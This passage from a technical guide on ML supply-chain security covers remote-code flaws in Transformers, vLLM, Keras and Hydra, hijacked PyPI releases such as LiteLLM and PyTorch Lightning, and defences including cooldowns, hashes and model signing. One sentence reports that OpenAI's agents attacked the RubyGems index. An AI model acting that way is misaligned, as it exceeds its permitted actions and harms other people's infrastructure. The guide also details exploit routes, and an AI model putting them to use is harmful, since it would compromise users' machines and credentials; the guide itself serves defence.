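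The same function had a more serious gap for models in local folders. It treated any local folder as trusted and ran its `generate.py` without requiring `trust_remote_code`. As with Diffusers, someone who downloaded a repository to handle it more carefully lost the protection that the hub version had. SemanticDiff's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* shows a change to Transformers that closes the gap.

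### Tools that set the flag themselves

Many people use Transformers only through a server program, and that program's developers decide what value it passes for the trust flag.

LMDeploy, a toolkit for serving language models, always passed `True`, a hardcoded value that users had no option to change. Anyone who mistyped a repository name or followed a bad tutorial could run a stranger's Python without agreeing to it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026) reproduces the report, which GitHub lists as GHSA-9xq9-36w5-q796.

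According to the report's May 2026 revision, the flaw does not let an outsider attack a server over the network, because the user chooses the model. The revision also rejects the label "supply-chain", although the later entry, OSV's *CVE-2026-46517* (2026), still uses it. The finder lowered the score to 5.5 because the user must load a model. CVSS has no such adjustment and already accounts for user action, which explains why GitLab lists 7.8 for the same ratings. Another entry for the same hard-coded setting, GitLab's *CVE-2026-46432* (2026), describes a worse situation, where an attacker can change the model path in a server's settings. All versions up to 0.12.3 have the flaw, and version 0.13.0 fixes it.

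vLLM does have a trust setting, off by default, but its developers had to repair it repeatedly:

- GitLab's *CVE-2025-66448* (2025) describes a configuration class for one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models. The class followed any `auto_map` entry it found, then fetched and ran the code, even when the caller had set the flag to `False`.
- OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) covers versions from 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.14.0. While choosing a model class at startup, vLLM imported the code behind every `auto_map` entry without testing the flag. The code ran before the server had accepted a single request, so an attacker needed no access to the server, only influence over which model it loaded.
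- OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) covers versions from 0.10.1 up to, but not including, 0.18.0. The files for two model types, Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5, passed `True` when loading a component such as the image processor. The earlier fixes were already in place, but these calls were on different paths.

OSV scores each of the last two flaws at 8.8. The sequence suggests that more such calls may turn up, because vLLM supports many models and each model's file can make its own calls to Transformers. Searching a program's source for `trust_remote_code=True` takes a few seconds and would have found the third flaw, but not the second, where the code never checked the flag.

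### Configurations that can name any function

An `auto_map` entry points to a Python file in a repository. Some libraries let a configuration name any class or function already on the machine, along with the values to pass to it. An attacker then doesn't have to supply a Python file, because Python's standard functions can run commands.

In Hydra, a configuration tool maintained by Meta, an entry called `_target_` holds the name of something to build, and other entries hold its arguments. Developers usually mean the target to be a class, such as a type of layer, but Hydra's `instantiate` function will call any function it can find, including `exec`, which runs text as Python code. Unit 42 found libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple that passed settings from downloaded models to `instantiate` without checking them.

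NVIDIA's NeMo framework packs each model into an archive with a settings file called `model_config.yaml`. The vulnerable call ran before NeMo began building the model, so an attack depended little on the rest of the archive. Unit 42 counted more than 700 models in this format on Hugging Face in January 2026 and dates the flaw to 2020 or earlier.

Salesforce's Uni2TS, a library for forecasting models, stored its weights only in safetensors files. Its flaw was that it passed one setting from `config.json` to Hydra. FlexTok, which researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL published for processing images, could also take its settings from the safetensors file itself. The header of a safetensors file can hold descriptive text, which is harmless to read, but FlexTok decoded that text and passed it to Hydra. A safetensors file could therefore carry an attack on FlexTok users, even though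 the format itself worked as designed.

NVIDIA fixed NeMo in version 2.3.2, which checks each `_target_` against a list of permitted packages. That check is not enough on its own because many modules import others, so a name that begins with `nemo.` can lead through NeMo's own files to Python's `os` module and its command functions. NeMo therefore also looks up the object the name refers to and checks that it belongs to an expected class or module. FlexTok's developers added a list of permitted classes in June 2025, and Salesforce released a similar fix on 31 July. The NVIDIA and Salesforce CVEs are both rated High.

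Hydra's maintainers took the weaker approach of blocking dangerous names. NVD's *CVE-2026-68508 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, says that version 1.3.4 adds this blocking. Unit 42 had already shown that an earlier draft of the block list was easy to evade by reaching the same function under another name, and Hydra's documentation warned users not to rely on the list alone. On 6 October 2026, another NVD entry, CVE-2026-106442, recorded ways around the blocking. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Hydra-Core package* (2026) says that an attack requires some program to pass attacker-controlled settings to Hydra, so having Hydra installed is not enough.

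By December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious files that used these flaws. It had also identified more than a hundred Python libraries that models on Hugging Face rely on. Almost 50 of these libraries use Hydra in some way, but Unit 42 does not say how many of those are vulnerable.

Keras, a library for building neural networks, has the same problem with its own format. The `config.json` in a `.keras` archive lists the layers to build. One type, the Lambda layer, can hold an arbitrary Python function, which Keras's `safe_mode` setting blocks. After researchers found a way around this setting, the developers restricted configurations to functions from Keras and its companion packages. But according to OSV's *GHSA-c9rc-mg46-23w3* (2025), one of those approved functions, `get_file`, downloads a file from any address to any folder. A malicious model could use it to replace the file that lists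 who may log in to the machine. Version 3.11.0 fixed this.

Others found more direct ways around safe mode. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025) describes a configuration that called Keras's function for turning safe mode off, then loaded a Lambda layer from the same archive. OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025) reports that Keras silently ignored the safe mode setting for files in the older `.h5` format. In Keras 3.13.0, a layer that wraps TensorFlow models could load one from a location the attacker chose. OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026) says that the attacker's code ran when the user put data through the model, so loading the model without incident did not show that it was safe.

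The most recent of these flaws came from a single line of code in Keras 3.14 that treated an unset `safe_mode` as "off" in certain calls, including `clone_model`. *CVE-2026-12481*, an analysis by the security company Corgea, found the line in versions 3.14.0 and 3.14.1, although the official description names only 3.14.0. Version 3.15.0 treats an unset value as "on".

### Checking an installation

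A reader can look for most of these problems without loading a model. The first step is to run `python -m pip list` and compare the output with this table. The command lists packages only in the current Python environment, so each environment and container needs its own check.

| Package | Lowest version with the fixes | What to check besides the version |
|---|---|---|
| `transformers` | 5.5.0 | Whether `kernels` is installed, which CVE-2026-4372 requires; CVE-2026-80047 affects later versions too |
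| `diffusers` | 0.38.0 | Calls that use `custom_pipeline` or load a local folder |
| `vllm` | 0.18.0 | Who can change the model path |
| `lmdeploy` | 0.13.0 | Who can change the model path |
| `keras` | 3.15.0 | Any `.h5` files from outside |
| `nemo_toolkit` | 2.3.2 | `_target_` entries in each archive's `model_config.yaml` |
| `hydra-core` | 1.3.4 | Which programs pass it settings from downloaded models |

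The second step is to search the files that earlier loads left. On Linux or macOS, these commands list suspicious configurations, any file called `None.py`, and all cached Python modules. They only read files. If someone has moved the Hugging Face cache, the paths need to change to match.

```sh
find -L ~/.cache/huggingface/hub -name "*.json" -size -1000k \
  -exec grep -lE '_(attn|experts)_implementation_internal|"trust_remote_code"|"_target_"' {} +

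find -L ~/.cache/huggingface/hub -name "None.py"

find ~/.cache/huggingface/modules -name "*.py"
```

A downloaded configuration should not contain `_attn_implementation_internal`, because Transformers removes that field whenever it saves a model. If the field contains a repository name and the machine had a vulnerable version of Transformers with `kernels` installed, the code in that repository has probably run. A `trust_remote_code` entry can be harmless, but a value of `true` in a stranger's file needs an explanation.

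Entries called `_target_` are normal in models built with Hydra. Palo Alto Networks flags such a model only if the target also contains suspicious code, according to its *PAIT EXDIR 101*. Warning signs include `exec`, `eval` or `os.system` anywhere in the target's name, and arguments that contain Python code. The search does not open NeMo archives or safetensors headers, so those need to be checked separately.

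The modules folder also holds code that the user has approved, sorted by account and model name. A file from an account that nobody remembers approving may be left over from CVE-2026-80047, and if so, it may not have run. An empty result is weaker evidence than a match, because someone may have cleared the cache, or an attacker whose code has already run may have removed the files.

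## Installing a framework and its dependencies

The flaws in Transformers, Diffusers and vLLM were mistakes by the libraries' developers, and upgrading removes them. But an upgrade can also install an attacker's code. Between 2022 and 2026, attackers repeatedly published malicious packages under the names of real machine-learning packages. These could steal passwords and access keys from anyone who installed them, even someone who never loaded an untrusted model.

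### What an installer does

When a user runs `pip install transformers`, pip, Python's standard installer, gets a list of Transformers versions from a package index. It rules out versions that are incompatible with the user's Python version or with any limits the user has set, and normally picks the newest of the rest. Then it reads that version's dependencies.

Most packages accept a range of versions for each dependency. In a process called resolving, pip starts with the newest version of each dependency in its range, reads that version's own dependencies, and continues until it has a set that satisfies every requirement. Someone who runs the same command a week later may get different code, often in packages they didn't know they had.

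pip uses PyPI as its package index by default. The `--index-url` option replaces PyPI with another index, while `--extra-index-url` adds an index alongside PyPI. PyTorch users often need a second index because PyTorch's developers host builds for particular GPUs on their own index.

pip then downloads a file for each package, in one of two forms. A wheel is a ready-made archive that pip unpacks into a folder called `site-packages`, without running any of the package's code. A source distribution has to go through a build first, and the build runs a script that the publisher wrote. The option `--only-binary :all:` makes pip refuse source distributions, though the installation then fails if a package has no suitable wheel.

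### When a package's code runs

A source distribution can run code during installation. Code in a wheel normally runs only when a program imports the package, so a machine that downloaded a malicious wheel but never imported the package may be unaffected.

A package can install files that run code in every later Python process, including programs that never use the package. Each time Python starts, it reads the files in `site-packages` whose names end in `.pth`. These files list extra folders to search for packages, but Python executes any line in them that begins with `import`. It also imports `sitecustomize.py` if that file exists.

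Two malicious releases of LiteLLM in March 2026 differed in what triggered their malware. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* describes LiteLLM as a library that routes a program's requests to language models from different companies through one interface. It often has access to the keys for several paid AI services, though tampering with it doesn't alter a model's architecture because it implements no layers. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported that the security company Endor Labs found that the malware in version 1.82.7 ran when a program imported certain parts of the package. Version 1.82.8 also had a startup file, so starting any Python process ran the malware.

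PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the malware ran on install. That is inaccurate for version 1.82.7, in which the malware ran only when the package was imported. Installing 1.82.8 did not run the malware either, but the next use of pip would have, so the distinction hardly matters for that version.

Startup files also make it risky to check a machine with Python, since opening Python to look for the malware runs it again. This command for Linux and macOS lists startup files without starting Python:

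```sh
find / \( -name "*.pth" -o -name "sitecustomize.py" \) \
  -path "*-packages/*" 2>/dev/null
```

Some results will be legitimate, because packaging tools use `.pth` files too. People also save PyTorch weights with the same ending, though rarely in this folder. A startup file is plain text and usually a line or two long. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the one in LiteLLM 1.82.8 held 34,628 bytes of encoded text. A short file can be just as dangerous if it imports another file that contains the malware.

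### One name on two indexes

PyTorch's developers release a test version every night and distribute these nightly builds through their own package index. In December 2022, the nightly builds for Linux depended on a package called `torchtriton`, which they also kept on that index. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and people who installed the Linux nightly build with pip from 25 to 30 December received that package instead.

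Pip has no order of preference between a main index and an extra one. It pools the files from both and takes the best match, usually the highest version number, so listing the trusted index first gives no protection. PyTorch's (2022) explanation that PyPI takes precedence over other indexes is therefore not strictly accurate. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine at the time, compared the attack to dependency confusion, an established method of attacking organisations that mix public and private indexes.

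The malicious program ran when code imported the `triton` package, which PyTorch does not do by default. It collected the machine's name, its environment variables (settings that often include passwords), the user's SSH keys for logging in to other machines, and up to 1,000 files from the home directory. It sent all this out as DNS queries (the lookups that turn website names into network addresses), which firewalls seldom block.

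The package had more than 2,300 downloads over the week. The number of victims was lower, since some people would have installed it without importing `triton`. Users of PyTorch's stable releases were not at risk.

PyTorch's developers replaced the dependency with one called `pytorch-triton` and registered a dummy package on PyPI so that nobody could repeat the attack. Any organisation with private packages can reserve their names on PyPI in the same way. This protects only the names it remembers to reserve, and a user can't do it on a publisher's behalf.

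### Releases published with stolen access

The `torchtriton` attacker needed only an unclaimed name, but taking over an existing PyPI package requires the ability to publish as its owner. This happened on 30 April 2026 to PyTorch Lightning, a library that handles the routine parts of training a PyTorch model. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) describes the malicious versions, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, which appeared 13 minutes apart.

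Both ran malware when imported. A changed `__init__.py`, the file Python runs first when it imports a package, started a hidden background process. That process downloaded Bun, a program for running JavaScript, and used it to run an 11-megabyte script that the attacker had made hard to read. The script collected keys for Amazon, Microsoft and Google cloud services and for GitHub. It also tried to use stolen tokens to publish infected versions of other packages.

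Sonatype found the same malware in 2.6.3, which users might have mistaken for a fix because it came out minutes after a suspicious version. The code that loaded the malware and the package's description had small changes, which Sonatype believes the attacker made to avoid detection.

Hopper (2026) reported the same day that neither version matched a release on Lightning's GitHub page, where the newest was still 2.6.1 from January. Anyone reading the source code there would therefore have missed the malware. Lightning averaged about 311,000 downloads a day. The security company Socket flagged both releases 18 minutes after upload, and PyPI quarantined the project that day.

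How the attacker got in remains uncertain. Sonatype blames a compromised publisher account, but Lightning's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), still described the cause as under investigation on 12 May. The best technical evidence comes from upload records in Safety's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*. The bad releases came from a machine with Python 3.14.3, while the legitimate release used for comparison came from one with 3.9.25. Lightning's normal release process publishes three related packages within seconds of each other, but the attacker published only `lightning`. Safety concludes that someone probably used valid credentials outside the normal process, though the records can't show where those credentials came from.

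Lightning is on PyPI as both `lightning` and `pytorch-lightning`, and sources disagree about which package was affected. OSV's entry lists `pytorch-lightning`, while Safety and Hopper both identify `lightning`. Based on the upload records, `lightning` is more likely, but anyone checking their own machine can easily search for both names.

*Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Microsoft saw the malware active on only a small number of devices. Microsoft can count only what its security products detect, so this number is weak evidence about Linux training servers that don't run them.

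### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

An attacker can also get publishing access from the build server, the machine that automatically tests a project's code and publishes its releases. Many open-source projects use GitHub's build servers, which follow a file of instructions called a workflow. Since anyone can propose a change to a public project, these servers often handle code from strangers.

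GitHub normally withholds a project's secrets from workflows that test a stranger's proposed code change. A setting called `pull_request_target` lifts that restriction for tasks such as labeling the proposal. If the same workflow also runs the proposed code, the stranger can read the secrets. Attackers exploited this setting in December 2024 against Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library.

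The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 began with a mistake of this kind in Trivy, a security scanner made by Aqua that many projects run on their build servers. According to Akamai (2026), attackers exploited a misconfigured `pull_request_target` workflow in Trivy's GitHub repository to steal an access token, which they used about three weeks later. Aqua learned of the intrusion and replaced its credentials, but not all at once. It later said that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to copy the new ones.

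On 19 March a criminal group called TeamPCP used its access to point Trivy's release tags on GitHub at malicious code. Projects whose workflows referenced Trivy by one of those tags downloaded the malware at their next build and ran it in an environment that held their secrets. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that the group used the same methods against Checkmarx's tools on 23 March and compromised LiteLLM a day later.

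LiteLLM's build server ran Trivy to look for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the developers believe the attackers obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials through Trivy, and PyPI's report states this as fact. The attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release process and uploaded two versions directly to PyPI, so the source code on GitHub stayed clean, as it did with Lightning.

LiteLLM says the malicious releases were live for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Daniel Hnyk, cited in *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026), put the period at 46 minutes and counted 46,996 downloads. He also found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88 per cent of which had version requirements that allowed the malicious releases.

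That percentage is weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems, because library authors have good reason to accept a range of versions. If two libraries each required a different exact version of LiteLLM, nobody could install both together. The person who assembles the final program has to fix the versions. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a packaged copy of the program with everything it needs, used fixed versions and escaped the attack.

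A bug in the malware helped expose it. The startup file launched a new Python process, which read the same file and launched another, until the computer ran out of memory. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, found the malware when he investigated why his machine had frozen.

In August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in under an hour during the March attack, and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. The presence of a company's domain in the data doesn't prove that attackers entered its systems.

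### LiteLLM's second compromise

LiteLLM's developers tightened their release process after March. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the changes, which included signing Docker images and releasing from a private repository. The developers also adopted trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts uploads from a named workflow, so the project no longer keeps a permanent upload token that someone could steal. Only an account tied to one laptop in the office could approve a release.

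LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that this improved process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026. The developers first suspected that the attacker had entered through a recently patched vulnerability and taken access tokens from log files. Their full investigation found a different cause, summarised in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026).

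In May a developer accidentally published a configuration file that contained the master key to one of LiteLLM's internal services. The team noticed quickly and removed the file, but never cancelled the key. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the service, which stored a GitHub token belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's organisation. The attacker could use that token to change any of the organisation's repositories. The attacker then added temporary workflows that captured two engineers' tokens, and deleted the records minutes later.

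On 21 October the attacker switched off the protections on the release code and pointed the release process at `Berri-AI/litellm`, a copycat of `BerriAI/litellm`. The laptop rule should still have prevented publication, but the team had relaxed it that week so that any two engineers could release urgent fixes more often. The attacker held two engineers' tokens, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

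PyPI served the malicious version from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the Docker images stayed up until 14:20, under the tags `latest`, `main-latest` and `main-stable` and the version number. People who chose `main-stable` because it sounded safest therefore received the malware too. The Docker image had been the safe choice in March. Identifying an image by its digest, a hash of its contents, protects against a tag being moved to a different image.

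Trusted publishing proves that an upload came from a particular workflow, but it doesn't protect against an attacker who can rewrite that workflow.

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, suffered a similar attack on 17 November. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that attackers released two malicious versions in roughly half an hour. *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the second appeared after PyPI had quarantined the first, so the quarantine had not ended the attackers' access. Both versions used a startup file and also installed Microsoft's genuine core package, so the toolkit worked normally.

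In a report linked by Willison (2026), Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx say that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, the main package index for the Ruby language, in May 2026.

### Choosing an index and fixing versions

Each package should come from one index that the user has chosen for it. With pip, this means avoiding `--extra-index-url`. A user can install PyTorch first with `--index-url` set to PyTorch's own index, then run a second command that installs everything else from PyPI. uv, a newer installer, lets a project assign each package to a named index. If the project marks that index as explicit, uv won't search it for any other package.

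A lock file records the exact version of every package in an installation, including indirect dependencies. uv writes one called `uv.lock`, which also stores a hash of each package file.

```sh
uv lock                              # choose versions and write uv.lock
uv sync --locked                     # install what uv.lock lists
uv lock --upgrade-package litellm    # later, upgrade one package
```

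A project with a lock file from before 24 March would have kept its older LiteLLM throughout the attack, but a lock file protects a project only until someone upgrades. Hopper notes that build servers that ran `uv sync --upgrade` while the bad Lightning release was up would have installed it, because that option chooses versions again instead of keeping the locked ones. Upgrading deliberately and reading which versions changed is safer. In a large project, a framework upgrade may change dozens of lines in the lock file, and somebody could have tampered with any of the packages listed there.

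A lock file created during the 40 minutes in March would have locked in the malicious version. Later installations from PyPI would fail, but a machine with a saved copy might keep using it.

Organisations can go further with an internal mirror, a private index that holds copies of approved packages. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder recommended one after the Microsoft attack. A mirror puts the decision about new versions in one place, so developers and build servers can't install an unapproved release by accident. Someone has to maintain it, though, and developers may bypass it if approval takes too long.

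Some mirrors pass requests on to PyPI and keep a copy of each package they fetch. These give little protection against a new malicious release, and can keep serving it after PyPI has removed it. LiteLLM's March warning covered installs up to 16:00 UTC, more than four hours after the bad versions had left PyPI. The warning gave no reason for the longer period, but saved copies are a likely one. A mirror that combines private and public packages can also recreate the `torchtriton` problem unless it reserves the private names.

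### How long to wait before upgrading

Most of these releases disappeared quickly, so a user could have avoided them by refusing anything very new. With a waiting period, or cooldown, the installer ignores files uploaded less than a set number of days ago. Willison calls this probably the best current defence, because someone else may find the malware during the wait.

Waiting before installing a new release protects a user completely only if the wait is longer than the time a malicious release stays available. The table shows how much of that time would have remained after the wait in each case.

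| Release | Time on PyPI | One-day wait | Three-day wait | Seven-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `torchtriton` | About 5 days | About 4 days of risk | About 2 days of risk | No risk |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 40 to 46 minutes | No risk | No risk | No risk |
| Lightning 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 | Less than a day | No risk | No risk | No risk |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 1 hour 44 minutes | No risk | No risk | No risk |

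A one-day delay would have been enough in every case from 2026. There is also some real evidence from the October attack. GMO Flatt Security, a Japanese company, sells a service that holds back new PyPI releases for three days. ITmedia's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026) reports the company's claim that none of its users were harmed. The company has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is consistent with the release having been available for under two hours.

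The `torchtriton` attack is the reason to set a waiting period of a week rather than a day. However, a rule that covered every package would also have blocked PyTorch's nightly builds, which people install to get code from the past few hours. Users would have had to exempt PyTorch's own index and keep the rule for PyPI.

In recent versions of uv, a seven-day wait takes two lines in the project's `pyproject.toml` file:

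```toml
[tool.uv]
exclude-newer = "7 days"
```

The setting relies on upload times, which some private indexes don't provide. PyPI now refuses new files for releases more than 14 days old, which prevents an attacker with publishing access from adding a malicious file to an old version that people have trusted for years.

If everyone waited to install new releases, there might be nobody left to notice a bad one. The March attack on LiteLLM, for example, came to light when a user's computer froze. This is less of a concern for the other 2026 attacks, because security companies now examine new uploads themselves. Socket flagged Lightning in 18 minutes, and a researcher at the security company Upwind reported LiteLLM 1.107.0 within half an hour.

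Such companies are good at spotting code that reads passwords or contacts an unfamiliar server. A release that changed only a model's arithmetic would do neither, and could easily stay available for longer than any reasonable wait. So these short removal times don't apply to attacks on a model's outputs.

Waiting also delays security fixes. Transformers 5.3.0, which closed the kernel-loading flaw, came out on 4 March 2026, and someone with a seven-day rule would have received it on 11 March. The flaw had already been open for about six months, but the week after a fix comes out can be the riskiest, because attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Users can't always make an exception to the rule for a security fix, because the public alert may come long after the fix, as it did for this flaw.

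Waiting a week before upgrading is still a sensible default for most users. A hijacked release can compromise them through a routine upgrade alone, and LiteLLM's users faced two such releases in seven months. An attack through the Transformers flaw, by contrast, required both a malicious model and the optional `kernels` package. Users waiting for a fix can often reduce the risk in other ways, in this case by removing `kernels` or loading only models they already trust.

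If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, or if the server accepts requests from the public, the user should install the fixed version at once and lift the waiting period for that version alone. Before installing it, they should confirm the version number in the project's security advisory and check that GitHub has a matching release. Lightning 2.6.3 would have failed the second check, but LiteLLM 1.107.0 would have passed because GitHub had a clean source tag for that version while PyPI served the malicious package.

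## Checking hashes, signatures and build records

A release from the right publisher can still contain malware, as LiteLLM 1.107.0 did. A stronger check compares the downloaded file with something harder for an attacker to change, such as a hash recorded months earlier or a rebuild from the public source.

### Hashes recorded in advance

Someone stores the hash of a file they have reason to trust. Later, a program hashes the file it is about to use and compares the two hashes. The usual algorithm is SHA-256, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash. A match therefore shows that the file is the same as the one hashed earlier, but not that it is safe.

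pip can check every package this way, but an ordinary installation has no protection against remote tampering, according to pip's *Secure installs*. To turn the check on, the user writes an exact version and a hash for each package in a requirements file:

```
timm==1.0.20 \
    --hash=sha256:<64 hexadecimal digits>
```

The user then installs from that file:

```sh
python -m pip install --require-hashes --only-binary :all: -r requirements.txt
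```

pip now demands a hash for every package, including indirect dependencies, and stops if one is missing. An attacker could otherwise put malicious code in any package that the list left out. Version ranges are not allowed either, because the next release in the range would have a different hash. Many packages have a separate file for each operating system, so one entry can list several hashes. Version 26.2 of pip added an option, `--no-require-hashes`, for projects that combine published packages with local folders. With that option, pip checks only the packages that have hashes, which reopens the gap.

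uv is less strict by default. According to docs.rs' *uv_configuration/hash.rs*, a page of uv's source code, it checks a hash if there is one and carries on if there isn't. Its lock file normally has hashes for packages from PyPI, so this matters most for handwritten requirements files. The `--require-hashes` option makes hashes compulsory in uv too.

PyPI also supplies a hash with each download link, which pip uses to detect damaged downloads. An attacker who controlled the index could replace the file and its hash together, so pip doesn't count this hash towards the requirement.

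pip can help write the list, because it displays the hashes of the files it fetched when the user turns on hash checking without supplying any. This is convenient, but like a new lock file it approves whatever the index served that day. If that was malware, every later check would confirm the malicious file. No hash can reveal a change that happened before anyone computed it. A better source is a copy that somebody downloaded before the suspicious period, or a hash that the publisher announced somewhere other than the download server.

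Pip's cache has a smaller gap. When pip reuses a cached wheel that it built from a source distribution, it compares the user's hash with the stored hash of the original source, not the wheel's. On a shared build server, someone who can write to the cache could therefore alter the wheel and the check would still pass. The `--only-binary :all:` option avoids this.

### One changed byte in the model code

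Suppose a team uses an image classifier like the one in Hugging Face's guide. A folder called `classifier` contains its weights, its configuration and two Python files. A second folder, `packages`, contains the wheels for PyTorch, Transformers, timm and their dependencies. After reviewing the model, the team makes a manifest, a list of all these files with their hashes:

```sh
find classifier packages -type f -exec sha256sum {} + > approved.sha256
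```

Later, an attacker edits one character of `modeling_resnet.py`. In the line `logits = self.model(tensor)`, which computes the classifier's scores, the attacker replaces the space after the equals sign with a minus sign. The line is still valid Python and the file is the same length, but every score now has the opposite sign, so the classifier ranks the least likely label first.

Before the next deployment, the team checks the files against the manifest:

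```sh
sha256sum --quiet --check approved.sha256
```

The command prints the name of the altered file:

```
classifier/modeling_resnet.py: FAILED
sha256sum: WARNING: 1 computed checksum did NOT match
```

Everything else matches. pip's hash mode would not have detected the change, because the attacker didn't alter the packages. A team that checked only the weights file, which is the largest and seems the most important, would have deployed the altered classifier.

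`sha256sum` reads only the files on its list, so it ignores new ones. An attacker could add a file such as the `None.py` that worked against Diffusers, and the check would still succeed. In Bash, this command compares the two lists of names and prints any difference:

```sh
diff <(cut -c 67- approved.sha256 | sort) \
     <(find classifier packages -type f | sort)
```

Python may also run a copy that the manifest doesn't cover. Transformers copies custom model code into its own modules folder and imports it from there. Python saves compiled versions of source files in folders called `__pycache__` and can reuse them without recompiling. An attacker can alter a compiled file without changing the source or its hash. Building a fresh environment from the checked files is safer than checking one that has been in use for months.

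The manifest also needs protection. An attacker who can edit `approved.sha256` can replace the old hash with the hash of the tampered file, and the check will pass. The team can keep the manifest on a system that the attacker can't reach, or sign it.

### What a model signature covers

A publisher signs a file with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that file. An attacker who edits a signed manifest can't produce a valid new signature without the private key.

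Google (2025) argued that models need to be signed because people can't inspect weights, and weights sometimes come with arbitrary code. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool's format. The publisher's program hashes every file, writes the hashes into a manifest and signs the manifest. According to Sigstore's *model_signing*, the program can also split a file into pieces, called shards, and hash each one.

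The signature covers code and configuration as well as weights. Maruseac and colleagues list weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets among the files one signature can protect. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a manifest with the path and hash of every file in the model's repository, which would include any custom model code. If the publisher had signed the classifier this way, the changed byte in `modeling_resnet.py` would make verification fail.

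A model's signature doesn't cover files outside its repository. These include PyTorch, Transformers and timm, which come from a package index. If an `auto_map` entry points to a second repository, the signature covers the entry but not the code in that repository. A user can therefore verify a model successfully and then load it with altered code.

Many publishers would rather not guard a private key for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, lets them sign with an account they already have. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links a new key to that account. It also records the signature in a public log, where the publisher can look for signatures that someone else made in its name. To verify a model, the user states which account should have signed it:

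```sh
model_signing verify classifier \
  --signature classifier.sig \
  --identity "<EXPECTED SIGNER>" \
  --identity_provider "<LOGIN PROVIDER>"
```

Whether the result can be trusted depends on where the user learned the signer's identity. If they copied it from the model's page, an attacker who controls that page could have put their own account there. The specification also allows self-signed certificates and plain keys, which don't show who owns them, so the user needs to get the publisher's certificate or public key from a source they trust.

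Loaders do not normally check these signatures. Maruseac and colleagues present verification as a separate command, and the Transformers load call has no verification step. The user has to download the model, verify it and then load it from the same local folder. Passing the repository's name to `from_pretrained` after verification could fetch a newer, unverified version.

Adoption is at an early stage. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, reports that NVIDIA's NGC catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. tianpan.co's *Sign Your Weights* (2026) describes how teams commonly copy outside models into an internal registry with a script that verifies nothing, and keep no record of what the original files were. A signature added afterwards can reveal later changes to the copy, but not whether it ever matched the publisher's version.

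*model-signing 1.1.1*, the description of the OpenSSF tool's package, says signing lets users check claims about a model themselves instead of trusting whoever trained it. They can check who signed the files and whether anyone has changed them since. They still have to trust the developer about what the model does, because a developer who puts a backdoor in a model can still sign it. HiddenLayer therefore recommends scanning signed models, citing the attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, in which attackers inserted a backdoor into an update before the company signed and distributed it.

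### Build records for Python packages

A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source code and build process produced a file. PyPI's attestations rely on trusted publishing. When a GitHub workflow publishes a package, GitHub confirms the workflow's identity. The workflow then uses Sigstore to sign a statement that contains the file's hash, and the signing certificate identifies the repository and the workflow. PyPI checks the statement and publishes it with the package.

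PyPI had more than 20,000 attestations signed by publishers when it announced the feature in 2024, but that number doesn't measure how many users check attestations before installing a package. pip doesn't check them by default, and will install a release without one even if every earlier release had one. *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* (Martin-Jones) explains that users can look up attestations on PyPI or on deps.dev, a Google site that displays information about packages.

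Comparing a release with earlier ones is often the most useful part of this check. If a project has published from the same repository and workflow for a year, a new release that uses a different workflow or lacks an attestation needs an explanation. Many honest projects have never published attestations, so a missing one is suspicious only if the project normally publishes them.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

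Ultralytics was using trusted publishing when attackers released four malicious versions of its image-recognition library. Two had valid attestations and two had none.

The attack on Ultralytics began with two pull requests (proposed code changes) on GitHub, numbered 18018 and 18020, according to GitGuardian's *The Ultralytics Supply Chain Attack*. A pull request comes from a branch, a separate line of work named by its author, and the attackers used shell commands as the branch names. Ultralytics' `pull_request_target` workflow put these names in a command line without making them safe, so the project's build server ran the commands.

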